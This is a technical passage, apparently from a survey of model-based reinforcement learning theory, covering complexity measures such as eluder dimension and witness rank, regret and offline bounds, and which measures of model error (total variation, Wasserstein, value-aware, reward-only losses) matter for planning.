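The eluder dimension is the length of the longest list of state-action pairs such that, for each pair, some candidate model has a total error of at most ε on all earlier pairs but an error above ε on this one. (The definition printed by Wang and colleagues requires a single candidate that works at every pair, which would limit the list to one entry, but their proof allows the candidate to change from pair to pair.) With squared Hellinger distance as the error, the dimension of the original lock is 2^30 − 1, because each wrong code adds an entry to the list. With the light, it is 30, one for each digit. The dimension is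 at most SA for tabular models with S states and A actions, and it is also small for linear and generalised linear models.

Sun and colleagues define a second measure, the witness rank, using a matrix with a row and a column for every candidate model. Each entry is the column model's error in predicting the next transition after the row model's best policy has run in the real environment up to step h. The rank of this matrix is the number of data distributions that suffice to detect every wrong model. The formal definition also allows certain matrices with smaller entries, which can have a lower rank.

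Their algorithm runs the policy of the most optimistic remaining model. If the observed return is within ε/2 of the prediction, it stops and returns that policy. Otherwise the model must be inaccurate at some step, so the algorithm collects more data at that step and discards every candidate model that predicts the data badly. If W is the witness rank and total reward is at most 1, the number of episodes is of order H³W²A·log|𝒫|/ε², up to further logarithmic and technical factors.

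The witness rank is small for tabular environments, for environments whose transition matrix has low rank, and for some partially observed systems. It never exceeds the Bellman rank, which *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* (Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2016) introduced for a model-free algorithm. The witness rank can be exponentially smaller than the Bellman rank when the state consists of many variables that each depend on only a few others. Sun and colleagues construct a family of such environments in which a model-based method needs a number of episodes polynomial in H, while any model-free method that accesses states only through the candidate value functions and policies needs about 2^H. However, assuming that the model class contains the true transition model is stronger than assuming that a class of value functions contains the optimal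 one.

Another measure treats exploration as a game. Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, give the agent a reference model M̄, usually its current estimate, and let it choose a distribution p over policies. An opponent then picks the true model M from the class to maximise

average over π from p of [ J_M(π_M) − J_M(π) − λ · D²(M(π), M̄(π)) ].

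Here J_M is the return in model M, and π_M is the best policy in M. D² is the squared Hellinger distance, without the factor ½, between what the agent would observe when running π in M and in M̄. The first two terms together give the regret, the last measures the information the agent gains about M̄ being wrong, and λ sets their relative weight. The decision-estimation coefficient is the value of this game when both players play optimally.

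If the coefficient is at most v for every reference model, the regret over K episodes is at most K·v + λ·Est, where Est is the total squared Hellinger error of the agent's successive estimates. For a one-step choice among A actions, v is proportional to A/λ, and the best λ gives a regret bound of order √(A·K·Est). If the reference model for the lock without a light is one in which no code works, the agent can do no better than try a random code, which loses nearly 1 and almost never reveals anything. The value of the game therefore stays close to 1 until λ approaches half a billion.

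The coefficient also yields a lower bound on the regret of every algorithm. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* emphasises that the same quantity describes both how hard a problem is and how much an algorithm should explore. The upper and lower bounds don't fully match, because only the upper bound contains Est. *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2023) improves both bounds but leaves this gap, which is at most a factor of about log|𝒫| for a finite class.

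Worst-case results for neural networks are discouraging. Foster and colleagues report a lower bound of order 2^d for choosing actions when a single ReLU unit with d inputs determines the reward. Such a unit can output zero unless the action points close to one unknown direction, and the number of directions that are far apart grows exponentially with d. This resembles the combination lock, and with 30 inputs 2^d is already about a billion. Real environments may not behave like locks, but assuming that the model is a neural network does not exclude those that do. There seems to be no theorem showing that any of these measures is small for the general networks used as dynamics models.

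### Maximum likelihood with optimism

Wang and colleagues show that a standard method achieves nearly horizon-free regret. It keeps every model whose log-likelihood is within 4·log(K|𝒫|/δ) of the maximum and plans optimistically. They assume realizability, known rewards, the same transition probabilities at every step, and a total reward between 0 and 1 in every possible episode. With d for the eluder dimension, Var(π_k) for the variance of the total reward under π_k, and L for log(KH|𝒫|/δ)·log(KH), their bound is

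Regret(K) ≤ c · [ √(d·L·Σ_k Var(π_k)) + d·L ]

for some constant c, with probability at least 1−δ. H appears only inside logarithms.

The key tool is triangular discrimination,

D(p, q) = Σ (p − q)² / (p + q).

It lies between two and four times the squared Hellinger distance, so the likelihood guarantee controls it as well. (For the robot's forward command, it is 0.039.) For a quantity between 0 and 1, the means under p and q differ by at most

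4·√(variance under p × D) + 5D.

If D = 0.0001 and the standard deviation is 0.01, this is 0.0009. A bound that uses only the range of the quantity gives √(D/2), or 0.0071.

In the regret bound, the variance is that of the predicted value of the next state. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of √(variance × D) over all steps is at most √(total variance × total D). Within an episode, the one-step variances add up to the variance of the total reward, as in the tabular argument, and this is at most 1/4 however long the episode is. A bound based on the range would replace the total variance with the number of steps, KH, adding a factor of √H, which is about 32 for episodes of 1,000 steps.

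The lemma uses the variance of values in the learned model rather than of the true values, so Wang and colleagues bound the difference through a chain of higher moments. The agent also refits its model only between episodes, so it may visit a badly predicted state many times within one episode. To handle this, they set aside every episode that would multiply some candidate's accumulated error by more than four. The number of such episodes is proportional to d, up to logarithmic factors, and each adds at most 1 to the regret.

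Horizon-free regret bounds rely on a limit on total reward. If the agent can instead earn up to 1 at every step, both returns and regret can be H times as large.

Wang and colleagues call the bound second-order because it depends on variances. The second-order bound implies another of order √(d·L·K·J(π*)), which is small when even the best policy earns little reward. With deterministic transitions, the square-root term disappears, leaving only d·L. Increasing the number of 100-step episodes from 10,000 to a million then raises the bound by less than a factor of 2, whereas a bound that grows like √K would rise by a factor of 10. The combination lock is also deterministic, but its eluder dimension is so large that the bound is useless.

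The general method is simple, but its bound is looser than the best possible when the model class is a full table. Its leading term contains S^1.5·A, while the best possible rate contains √(SA). With S = 100 states and A = 10 actions, these factors are 10,000 and about 32.

Computation is a larger obstacle. Before every episode, the agent has to search over all policies and all models that fit the data. With a class of 2^30 models and a planner that needs one millisecond per model, trying them all takes 12 days. Sun and colleagues note that the constraints in their similar search are not convex, even in the tabular case. Wang and colleagues state that their algorithms are not computationally tractable. The theorem therefore bounds how much experience an agent with unlimited computing time needs, and it does not cover the neural-network methods people use in practice.

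### The same analysis for recorded data

Replacing optimism with pessimism gives a bound for a fixed dataset of K recorded episodes. The algorithm is the likelihood version of Uehara and Sun's pessimistic planner. For any comparison policy π′, Wang and colleagues show that its loss satisfies

J(π′) − J(π̂) ≤ c · [ √(C′·Var(π′)·log(|𝒫|/δ)/K) + C′·log(|𝒫|/δ)/K ].

For a finite class, the bound does not depend on H, even logarithmically. The only variance in the bound is that of the comparison policy, and if the transitions are deterministic, the loss shrinks like 1/K instead of 1/√K. Suppose C′ = 20, there are a million candidates and δ = 0.05. Ignoring constants, a loss of 0.01 requires about 34,000 recorded episodes in a deterministic environment. With the largest possible variance, the square-root term alone requires 840,000 episodes.

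The coefficient C′ differs from the one Uehara and Sun use. For every candidate model and time step, C′ compares the squared Hellinger error under π′ with the average error on the pairs that the dataset actually contains at that step. Wang and colleagues say that their horizon-free result does not hold with Uehara and Sun's definition. In their example of a finite C′, a policy that visits every state-action pair with probability at least ρ at every step gives C′ ≤ 2/ρ. But the example also assumes at least 2·log(SAH)/ρ² episodes. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, ρ can't exceed 0.0001, so the example requires at least about 2.8 billion episodes.

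### Newer upper and lower bounds

In 2026 the best known regret for tables lost its last dependence on the horizon. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, prove a bound of order

√(SAK) + S⁸A³,

up to logarithms of S, A, K and 1/δ, for total rewards of at most 1. The first term matches the lower bound for contextual bandits, in which each episode has a single step. With enough episodes, planning over a long horizon therefore requires essentially no extra experience.

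The best value of a state depends on how many steps remain, so each estimated transition distribution has to be accurate for H different value functions. Guaranteeing this for each function separately introduces a factor of log H into the bound. Zhou and colleagues use the fact that, with nonnegative rewards, values can only fall as time runs out. They round every value down to a multiple of ε, so the list of S rounded values can change at most S/ε times during an episode of any length. Rounding can create variance where there was almost none, so they treat values close to the average separately.

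The word "asymptotically" in the title matters. The table evaluates the bounds for 10 states, 2 actions and episodes of a million steps, ignoring constants and the other logarithms.

| Bound on regret | K = 10⁹ episodes | K = 10¹⁸ episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier, with log H: √(SAK·log H) + S²A·log H | 5.3 × 10⁵ | 1.7 × 10¹⁰ |
| Earlier, without H: √(S⁹A³K) | 2.8 × 10⁹ | 8.9 × 10¹³ |
| Zhou and colleagues: √(SAK) + S⁸A³ | 8.0 × 10⁸ | 5.3 × 10⁹ |
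| Lower bound: √(SAK) | 1.4 × 10⁵ | 4.5 × 10⁹ |

Regret can never exceed K, so the new bound is uninformative for the first 800 million episodes. In this example, it becomes tighter than the older bound with log H only after about 4 × 10¹⁵ episodes. The result establishes how regret grows in the long run, but the older bound is better for any realistic amount of data.

Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, prove upper and lower bounds that depend on variance for an agent that sees N expert demonstrations but no rewards. Their agent uses the same combination of maximum likelihood and optimism, and comes within ε of the expert after a number of episodes of order σ²·d·log|𝒫|/ε², where σ² bounds the variance of the return. In their hardest cases, every algorithm needs on the order of σ²·(log|𝒫|)²·e^(−N)/ε² episodes,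 so with few demonstrations the dependence on σ² and ε can't be improved in general. The lower bound weakens quickly as N grows, because e^(−N) is already about 0.00005 with 10 demonstrations.

All these results assume that the environment stays the same. *Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes* lets a small fraction ε of a table's entries change between deployments of n observations each. If Sε ≤ 2, the long-run average loss is of order √(ε/n). But the analysis assumes independent samples that cover every state and action, so it does not address exploration.

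### When no candidate model is right

Optimism relies on the true model being in the class. If it isn't, the highest predicted return may fall below the best real return, and the first step of the regret argument fails. Ross and Bagnell give a guarantee that holds without realizability, provided the agent is supplied with a good source of exploratory data.

Their method repeats three steps. It draws half of the new transitions from a fixed exploration distribution ν and half from runs of the current policy. It updates the model using all the data so far, and it plans a new policy in the updated model. Unlike their one-shot bound, the resulting guarantee does not contain the planned policy's coverage coefficient. For any comparison policy π′,

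J(π′) − J(π̂) ≤ ε_plan + C_π′ · γ/(1−γ)² · (ε_class + ε_online),

where π̂ is the best of the policies produced along the way and ε_plan is the average planning error.

Collecting the new data in equal parts from π_k and ν removes it. The bound in the simulation lemma depends on the average of the model's L1 errors under π_k and π′. The error under π′ is at most C_π′ times the error under ν. Since C_π′ is at least 1, this average is at most C_π′ times the average of the errors under π_k and ν, and the second average is the model's error on the new data.

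The model must therefore do well on each new batch, even though the batches come from changing policies. Ross and Bagnell use a no-regret online learning algorithm, whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. (This regret concerns prediction, not reward.) The gap between these losses, ε_online, typically shrinks like 1/√N over N rounds. The remaining term, ε_class, is the error of the best available model on all the data collected. Either the method finds a policy that competes with every well-covered π′, or no model in the class fits the combined data and the designer needs a better class. The designer cannot know the outcome in advance, because ε_class depends on data that the method has yet to collect.

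The jumping robot shows how the feedback works. After one lucky jump, its model predicts that every jump will land, so the robot jumps again. If that jump fails, as seven in ten do, the estimated success rate falls to one half and the predicted return falls from 9 to 4.5. Rolling forward, with a return of 7.92, is then the better plan.

The iterative method still depends on ν for exploration. In the combination lock example, C_π′ for the correct code is about a billion if ν comes from entering random codes, but close to 1 if it comes from watching someone open the lock. In simulated helicopter flights, the iterative method learned to hover with each of three exploration distributions, whereas the one-shot method did well with only one. Ross and Bagnell recommend balancing the exploratory data with data from the current policy, because a model from an imperfect class will otherwise fit the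 current policy's data and become less accurate on the exploratory data.

### Planning less in the learned model

The guarantee also needs a nearly optimal planner, which Talvitie notes in *Agnostic System Identification for Monte Carlo Planning* is rarely available in complex problems. Vemula, Song and colleagues (2023) add in *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL* that the number of model calls needed to plan by simulation can grow exponentially with the effective horizon, and that the agent must replan in every round.

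They avoid this by decomposing the loss differently. Let V̂ be the value function of the planned policy π̂ in the model, and let Â(s, a) = r + γP̂V̂ − V̂(s) be what the model predicts the agent would gain by taking action a once before returning to π̂. In terms of rewards, their identity is

(1−γ)·[J(π*) − J(π̂)] = E*[Â] + γ·E*[(P − P̂)V̂] + γ·Ê[(P̂ − P)V̂],

where E* averages over the real occupancy of π* and Ê over that of π̂. For the jumping robot, the three terms contribute −1.195, −0.095 and 6.300 to the loss of 5.01.

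Because of the first term, π̂ need not be optimal in the model. It is enough that no single change of action looks much better in the states that π* visits. If ν covers those states, the agent can search for such a policy there with a number of model calls polynomial in the effective horizon. The identity also contains only the values of π̂, which the agent can compute in the model, whereas the older decomposition requires the model's values for π*, which are unknown.

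The lazy method has a guarantee of the same form as Ross and Bagnell's, but the coverage coefficient multiplies the error in optimising the policy as well as the model error, so a poor ν does more harm. The advantage is that the model error is scaled only by the largest predicted cost of the agent's own policy. Ross and Bagnell's bound also involves the largest predicted cost of the expert's policy, which the agent does not optimise and which can be much higher. On the simulated helicopter, the lazy method learned a better policy from the same amount of real data and called the planner's most computationally intensive routine far less often.

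## Which measure of model error matters for decisions

The guarantees so far assume that the model's one-step error is small in total variation, or in a measure that bounds it. Jiang notes that under these guarantees, model-based methods accumulate error no faster than popular model-free ones, yet practitioners regard compounding error as a particular weakness of model-based methods. Jiang suggests that this discrepancy arises because the theorems and the practical methods concern different one-step errors.

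### Small squared error, impossible states

Maximum likelihood treats every possible next state as a separate label, which is awkward when the state is an image. Many deep-learning systems therefore use a deterministic model f̂(s, a) that predicts a single next state, and they minimise its squared distance from the recorded state. The TV error can be large even when this squared distance is small. Suppose a robot drives towards a post and swerves one metre to the left or right with equal probability. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the two outcomes, which puts the robot inside the post. The robot never ends up there, so the TV error is 1.

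The model's next prediction then starts from a state inside the post, and no dataset can contain such a state. A small TV error mostly prevents this. If the TV error is at most 0.01 in every state, the probability that a simulated run of 30 steps contains only possible transitions is at least 0.99³⁰, or about 74%.

*Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2016) shows how impossible states ruin planning in a simple video game. The player steers a spaceship, loses 1 point per bullet fired and earns 10 for hitting a target. The target's bullseye moves back and forth, and hitting its column earns another 10. Predicting where a bullseye goes next takes two successive images, but the model's input is only one, and it predicts each pixel separately. When a bullseye is in the centre, the model's best prediction is a 50% chance for the position on each side. Sampling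 the two positions independently produces exactly one bullseye only half the time. Images with two bullseyes or none never occur in the game, so the model has no training data on what follows them. Its next image contains more errors, and after a few steps whole targets disappear. This model has the lowest one-step error in its class but is useless for planning, even though a player can score well without aiming at bullseyes.

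This happens because the model class does not contain the true model, which also makes the TV error large, so the simulation lemma gives no useful guarantee. But one-step error also fails to distinguish useful models from useless ones. Talvitie describes another model in the same class that makes the same errors on real images but returns to sensible images after an impossible one. To obtain such a model, Talvitie trains it to predict the real next state from its own sampled predictions. For deterministic environments and simulated policies that ignore the state, Talvitie proves that the error measured this way bounds the error in predicted value at least as tightly as ordinary one-step error does.

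In a random environment, the same training can penalise a perfect model. Suppose a coin toss in the real environment lands heads. A perfect model simulates its own toss, which lands tails half the time. When that happens, the model correctly predicts that its coin stays on tails, but the training loss counts this as an error because the real coin shows heads.

### When distance is the right measure

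The exact formula for the return error contains the model's mistakes only through (P − P̂)V̂, the error in the average value of the next state. With a deterministic environment f and a deterministic model f̂, this is V̂(f(s, a)) − V̂(f̂(s, a)). Suppose V̂ is Lipschitz with constant L_V, which means that the values of two states differ by at most L_V times the distance between them. Then

|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ γ·L_V/(1−γ) · average over d^π of ‖f(s, a) − f̂(s, a)‖.

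A prediction that is off by a millimetre does little harm if positions a millimetre apart have nearly the same value. Jiang considers this smoothness a plausible reason why models trained on squared error sometimes work well. The practice is fully justified in linear control problems with quadratic costs. Minimising squared error there is equivalent to maximum likelihood if the noise is Gaussian with a known variance, and the value functions are quadratic and therefore smooth over any bounded region.

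For random environments, the matching measure is the Wasserstein distance W, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. It is also the most that the expected value of a function with Lipschitz constant 1 can differ between the two distributions, so |(P − P̂)V̂| ≤ L_V · W(P, P̂). *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) compares W with the alternatives on an environment that randomly adds or subtracts c₁, while the model adds or subtracts c₂. If c₁ is 0.90 metres and c₂ is 0.91 metres, the KL divergence is infinite and TV is 1, but W is 0.01 metres. For the robot that the model places inside the post, W is 1 metre. W therefore measures the error of the false average, which squared error cannot separate from unavoidable noise.

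The distance between states is useful for measuring model error only if it is related to their values. Asadi and colleagues generated 100,000 random ten-state environments, each with a random model. When each state's reward was its index, the Wasserstein error correlated strongly with the error in predicted value. When the rewards were random, it had no advantage over TV or KL.

Fan and Ramadge (2020), in *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that value functions in control are often not Lipschitz, or have a very large Lipschitz constant L_V. For example, a small push to a robot's leg can determine whether the robot falls and collects bad rewards from then on. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the value drops from 100 to 0 within one centimetre of a ledge. L_V is then 10,000 per metre, and for a model accurate to a millimetre the bound is 990, nearly ten times the largest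 possible return. Fan and Ramadge also note that L_V can grow in proportion to 1/(1−γ), so a bound that looks linear in the effective horizon may be quadratic.

### How distances grow along a trajectory

Asadi and colleagues also bound the error after many steps. Let e be the largest one-step Wasserstein error in any state, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of the model, so that applying the model to two states multiplies the distance between them by at most L. For a random model, they treat each step as a random choice among deterministic functions, and L is the largest Lipschitz constant among those functions. Let e_H be the distance between the predicted and real distributions after the same H actions.

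To bound e_H, consider a third distribution, produced by H − 1 real steps followed by one step of the model. It differs from the real distribution only in the last step, so it lies within e of it. It differs from the predicted distribution only in the input to the last step, and the model stretches that difference by at most L. Hence

e_H ≤ L·e_(H−1) + e,

and, starting from zero error,

e_H ≤ e·(1 + L + … + L^(H−1)) = e·(L^H − 1)/(L − 1).

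For L = 1 the sum is simply H·e. The table shows the bound for e = 0.01.

| Lipschitz constant L | After 10 steps | After 30 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.096 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.0 |
| 1.2 | 0.26 | 11.8 | 4.1 million |

These numbers offer another answer to Jiang's puzzle. TV errors at most add up, so 30 steps with a TV error of 0.01 each give a total of at most 0.3. Distances between predicted and true states can compound, because the same dynamics can stretch a gap by 20% at every step. A model with a tiny squared error can therefore show the explosive error growth that practitioners report without contradicting the simulation lemma.

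The bound is tight. If the real system is x′ = L·x and the model predicts x′ = L·x + e, every error pushes in the same direction and the gap equals the bound. In other cases the bound can be very loose. Asadi and colleagues give the example of a grid world with slippery moves, in which L is 2. After ten steps, the bound is 1,023 times the one-step error, although the grid is only a few cells wide.

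The argument also works with the two systems swapped, using H − 1 steps of the model followed by one real step. L is then the real environment's constant, so the bound can use the smaller of the two constants. This matters in practice because a designer can limit a neural network's constant by limiting its weights. A limit that is too strict prevents the network from fitting the environment, which raises e. In experiments on balancing a pole and swinging up a pendulum, Asadi and colleagues got the best policies with an intermediate limit.

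The bound assumes a fixed sequence of actions. When the actions depend on the state, the policy becomes part of the dynamics and can lower the Lipschitz constant L. For example, x′ = 2x + u has L = 2 under fixed actions, but the feedback u = −1.5x gives x′ = 0.5x, which has L = 0.5.

If the reward changes by at most L_r per unit of distance and γL is below 1, Asadi and colleagues obtain

|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ γ·L_r·e / ((1−γ)(1−γL)).

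With γ = 0.9, L_r = 1 and e = 0.01, the bound is 0.47 for L = 0.9, 0.9 for L = 1 and 9 for L = 1.1. Once L reaches 1/γ ≈ 1.11, there is no bound. They also show that the value function of such a model has a Lipschitz constant of at most L_r/(1−γL), so the formula agrees with the earlier one.

### Being right about values only

A designer can also measure (P − P̂)V directly. Value-aware model learning, which Farahmand and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains the model to predict the average value of the next state instead of the next state. For a given function V, its loss is the square of (P − P̂)V. Models with zero loss are called value-equivalent for V, because replacing P with P̂ doesn't change the result of applying the Bellman update to V.

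For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and a robot can stay on a charger that gives a reward of 0.6 per step, for a discounted return of 6. It can also drive off, which takes one step and leads to bay A or bay B with equal probability. Bay A has a weak charger that gives 0.5 per step. Bay B has the same weak charger and a strong one that gives 1 per step. Under a policy that only uses weak chargers, both bays have a value of 5, so a model that always predicts bay A has zero value-aware loss despite a TV error of 0.5.

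Ávila Pires and Szepesvári (2016), in *Policy Error Bounds for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Factored Linear Models*, emphasise how little a planner needs from its model. Let V̂ be the optimal value function in the model and π̂ the policy that is optimal there. Then in every state

V*(s) − V^π̂(s) ≤ 2γ/(1−γ) · max over (s, a) of |(P − P̂)V̂|,

where V* is the optimal value function in the real environment. They trace this bound back to work by Whitt in 1978. The model has to be right about one function only, and that function comes from the model itself. They call this "a self-fulfilling prophecy, prone to failure?" and then explain why it works. If (P − P̂)V̂ is zero everywhere, V̂ satisfies the optimal Bellman equation of the real environment as well as that of the model. That equation has only one solution, so V̂ = V* and π̂ is optimal.

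A model can lead to a bad policy even when V̂ is close to V*. In the fork example from the section on coverage, the left lane is worth 50 and the right lane 99.5. If the model swaps which lane each turn leads to, every state has the same optimal value in the model as in reality, but the planner turns left and loses 49.5. The bound of Ávila Pires and Szepesvári does reflect this error, because (P − P̂)V̂ is about 50 at the fork.

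A further bound applies to models that compress the state. In this bound, the factor 1/(1−γ) multiplies only the error that remains after compression. That error depends on V* and V^π̂, which the designer does not know, so the bound can guide the design of a model but cannot certify one.

Value-aware learning depends on value functions that nobody knows in advance. V̂ is only available after planning, and it changes whenever the model or the policy does. In the example with the two bays, once the policy learns to use the strong charger, bay B is worth 10 and driving off is worth 0.9 × 7.5 = 6.75. The value-equivalent model still predicts 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the planner chooses to stay and gives up 0.75 in value. The model's loss, before squaring, has risen from 0 to 2.5 although neither the model nor the environment has changed.

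One remedy is to refit the model whenever V changes, as the iterative version of the method does. The original version instead minimises the largest error |(P − P̂)V| over a class of functions V. This largest error is the TV distance if the class contains all functions that vary by at most 1, and the Wasserstein distance if it contains all functions with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. A larger class protects against more changes of policy, but it also makes the model use more of its limited capacity to reduce errors that may never affect a decision.

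### Losses for models that never predict an observation

In many recent systems, an encoder φ compresses each observation into a latent state, and the model predicts the next latent state rather than the next image. Jiang examines two common ways to train such models and constructs cases in which they fail, even when every candidate encoder predicts the rewards perfectly.

One approach scores how well the model predicts the next latent state φ(s′) from φ(s) and the action. It comes from the idea of bisimulation, in which observations may share a latent state only if they have the same rewards and the same probabilities for the next latent state. But the encoder also produces the target φ(s′), so training can lower the loss by making the target easier to predict. Suppose a robot enters room A or room C with equal probability. In A, turning left leads to a charger with probability 0.9 and turning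 right with probability 0.1. In C, these probabilities are reversed. The recorded turns are random. An encoder that keeps the rooms apart has a log loss of 0.693 for predicting the room and 0.325 for predicting whether the robot reaches the charger, or 1.018 in total. An encoder that merges the rooms has a lower total loss, with 0 for the room and 0.693 for the charger. However, the best policy based on its latent states reaches the charger only 50% of the time, compared with 90% when the rooms are kept apart.

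The right measure would be the loss beyond what unavoidable randomness causes. The amount of randomness is unknown and changes with the encoder, so a high loss may mean either a bad model or a good model of a noisy quantity. This problem disappears if the true latent dynamics are deterministic, because a good encoder can then bring the loss close to zero.

The other approach measures error only in rewards. Starting from a recorded state, the model replays the recorded actions and samples its own states. The loss is the squared difference between predicted and recorded rewards. People often call this the MuZero loss, after the 2020 system that used it to master Go, chess, shogi and Atari games. All encoders now have to predict the same quantity, but a wrong model can have a lower loss than the correct one.

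In Jiang's example, the robot again enters A or C with equal probability. Turning left earns 1 in A and 0 in C, and turning right earns 0 in A and 1 in C. A wrong model predicts that the robot always enters a room B, where either turn earns ½. The true model samples a room independently of the one the robot entered, so its predicted reward is off by 1 half the time, and its expected squared loss is ½. The wrong model is always off by ½, so its squared loss is ¼. The loss therefore favours the wrong model, and more data cannot correct this. A policy that turns left in A and right in C has a real return of 1, but the wrong model predicts ½.

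Jiang's last example shows that the reward loss can also need an exponential amount of data in a deterministic environment. In the real environment, actions do not affect the state, and the only reward comes after H steps and is 1 if the last action was L and 0 if it was R. The wrong model's state is the list of all actions so far. It predicts the same rewards, except that it predicts 100 for choosing R every time. If the recorded actions are random, they cover every state and action well, with a coverage coefficient of at most 2. But only one run in 2^H consists entirely of R, which for H = 30 is one in 1.07 billion. Until such a run appears, the wrong model fits the recorded rewards perfectly, and a planner that uses it will choose R every time and receive 0 instead of the predicted 100.

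Maximum likelihood would rule out this model almost at once, because after an early R it predicts a state that the data contradict. The reward loss does not measure errors in predicted states. Jiang observes that the example also fails if the data must cover the states that the policy visits in the learned model, since the list of R's never appears in the data. A designer can examine this condition by simulation, which is not possible for coverage in the real environment.

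### Correcting the bias towards certainty

Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, trace the preference for wrong models to a variance term. In practice, a value-aware loss compares the value of a state sampled from the model with the value of a recorded next state. Its expected value is

((P − P̂)V)² + variance of V under P̂ + variance of V under P.

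The last term is the same for every model. The middle term penalises a model for being random, even when the environment is random too. Jiang's numbers split into the same three terms, with the reward of the recorded action in place of V. The true model's error is 0 + ¼ + ¼, and the wrong model's is 0 + 0 + ¼.

The remedy is to estimate the middle term and subtract it. Similar variance terms in model-free learning are hard to remove because the agent cannot return to a real state and sample another outcome. A designer can sample the learned model as often as necessary, and two samples per state are enough. (The correction as printed is exact for two samples. With k samples, the subtracted term has to be divided by k − 1.)

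In Jiang's example, the subtraction gives both models a loss of ¼. The loss no longer favours the wrong model, but it cannot identify the right one, because every fixed sequence of actions has an expected reward of ½ in both. A loss based on the value function of the policy that reacts to the room can distinguish them. Under that policy, A and C have value 1 and B has value ½, so the squared error is 0 for the true model and ¼ for the wrong one.

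Voelcker and colleagues find a further problem when the same loss also trains the value function, as it does in MuZero. Suppose the model is perfect and the next state is worth either 0 or 1 with equal probability. The loss compares the estimated value of a state sampled from the model with a target from an independently sampled real state. It is therefore lowest when both states are valued at ½, and subtracting variance does not restore their individual values. Voelcker and colleagues recommend training the model with the corrected loss and the value function with an ordinary one-step value update.

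Most systems of this type use deterministic latent models, which have no variance to penalise. Voelcker and colleagues prove that, for a given value function V, a deterministic model can be enough even in a random environment. If the state space is connected and everything is continuous, the expected value of the next state lies between the lowest and highest values of V, so some state has exactly that value and the model can predict it. The theorem covers a single step and does not guarantee that training will find such a model. The predicted state also depends on V. In Jiang's example, predicting room B is correct for a policy that turns at random, but for the policy that reacts to the room, the model must predict A or C. Many systems add a squared loss on the latent state to stabilise training, which pushes the model towards predicting the average latent state. This is consistent with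 predicting a state that has the expected value only if V is a linear function of the latent state, up to a constant.

In tests on 1,000 small random environments, the corrected loss gave the most accurate values except where the environment was nearly deterministic. On seven difficult simulated tasks with humanoid and dog bodies, the correction clearly helped MuZero-style training on the humanoid but made little difference on the dog. Stochastic models beat deterministic ones on the dog, even though the simulator is deterministic. On the humanoid, a deterministic model did best overall. The theory shows which losses are biased, but not how much the bias reduces performance on a given task.

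### Predicting only the decision

If only the choice matters, an agent can skip predicting states. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* argues this for agents that write machine-learning programs and must decide which of two to run. In its example, a planner using a model fit by maximum likelihood always picks the worse of two options. Each option produces one reward bit and ten irrelevant bits. The reward bit is 1 with probability 0.8 for the better option and 0.3 for the worse one, while each irrelevant bit is 1 with probability 0.1 and 0.9, respectively. The model has one parameter per option for all eleven bits. The best fit is 0.16 for the better option and 0.85 for the worse one, so the planner loses 0.5 in expected reward every time. Fitting the same model to the reward bit alone gives the correct choice.

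The paper's direct selector, trained on 5,000 pairs of programs with known results, picked the better program in 79.4% of 12,438 new pairs. General-purpose language models did so in 53% to 62%. The selector had been trained on results from all 26 tasks and the language models had not, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of predicting decisions instead of outcomes. Before training, the selector scored 54.5%. After training, it scored 71.5% on pairs in which both programs were new to it. A selector of this kind is also less flexible than a transition model.

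### Training a simulator against the policies that will use it

Dann and colleagues keep the transition model but choose it with future policies in mind. Value-aware learning usually fits the model to the value function of the current policy. They instead look for the model that minimises

max over policies π of |J(π) − Ĵ(π)|,

so that no policy, whether current or future, has a badly wrong predicted return. This objective ignores anything without an effect on returns, such as static on a television in the background.

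Searching over all policies takes a lot of computation, so a critic replaces the maximum. The critic is a second network trained to distinguish real transitions from simulated ones. If the critic has to be Lipschitz, the game approximates the Wasserstein distance. The return error of every policy is then at most γ·L_V·C/(1−γ) times the average Wasserstein error on the data, where C is the largest coverage coefficient of any policy considered. This version no longer ignores irrelevant detail, because the critic may use any smooth function of the next state, including one that depends on the static on the television.

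To improve coverage, they treat the search for bad predictions as a reinforcement learning problem of its own. An agent acts in the real environment, and its reward in each state is the model's Wasserstein error there. If the best discounted return in this problem is G, then

|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ γ·L_V·G for every policy π.

The error-seeking agent collects data where the model is worst, and the designer refits the model to these data. Dann and colleagues call this relation a duality, but their theorem proves only the inequality. Errors that cancel out or leave values unchanged earn the agent as much reward as errors that affect the return, so the policy with the highest G may not have the largest return error.

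Their experiments use five simulated control tasks with initial data that under-represent difficult regions, such as ground contact. In those regions, a standard model's prediction error was 1.55 to 2.20 times as large as their method's. On the pendulum, their method reduced the error in difficult regions from 0.178 to 0.081 but raised the average error from 0.055 to 0.076, because it was less accurate in easier regions. However, the standard model had only the initial data, whereas their method could sample more where its errors were large.

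In another test, each method collected a million real steps, and a fresh policy then trained only in the resulting simulator. Policies trained in the new method's simulators came close to the best real return on all four tasks, while those trained in the standard simulators failed on three. The standard method collected its data by pursuing reward, so that data covered less of what a fresh policy would try. Neither experiment separates the benefit of the new loss from that of better data.

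## What happens when a policy is optimised against an imperfect model

A planner searches for the policy with the highest predicted return. A policy can rank first because it is good or because the model overestimates its return, so a wide search tends to find the errors that most inflate predicted return. This happens even when the model's predictions are right on average.

### Picking the highest of several predictions

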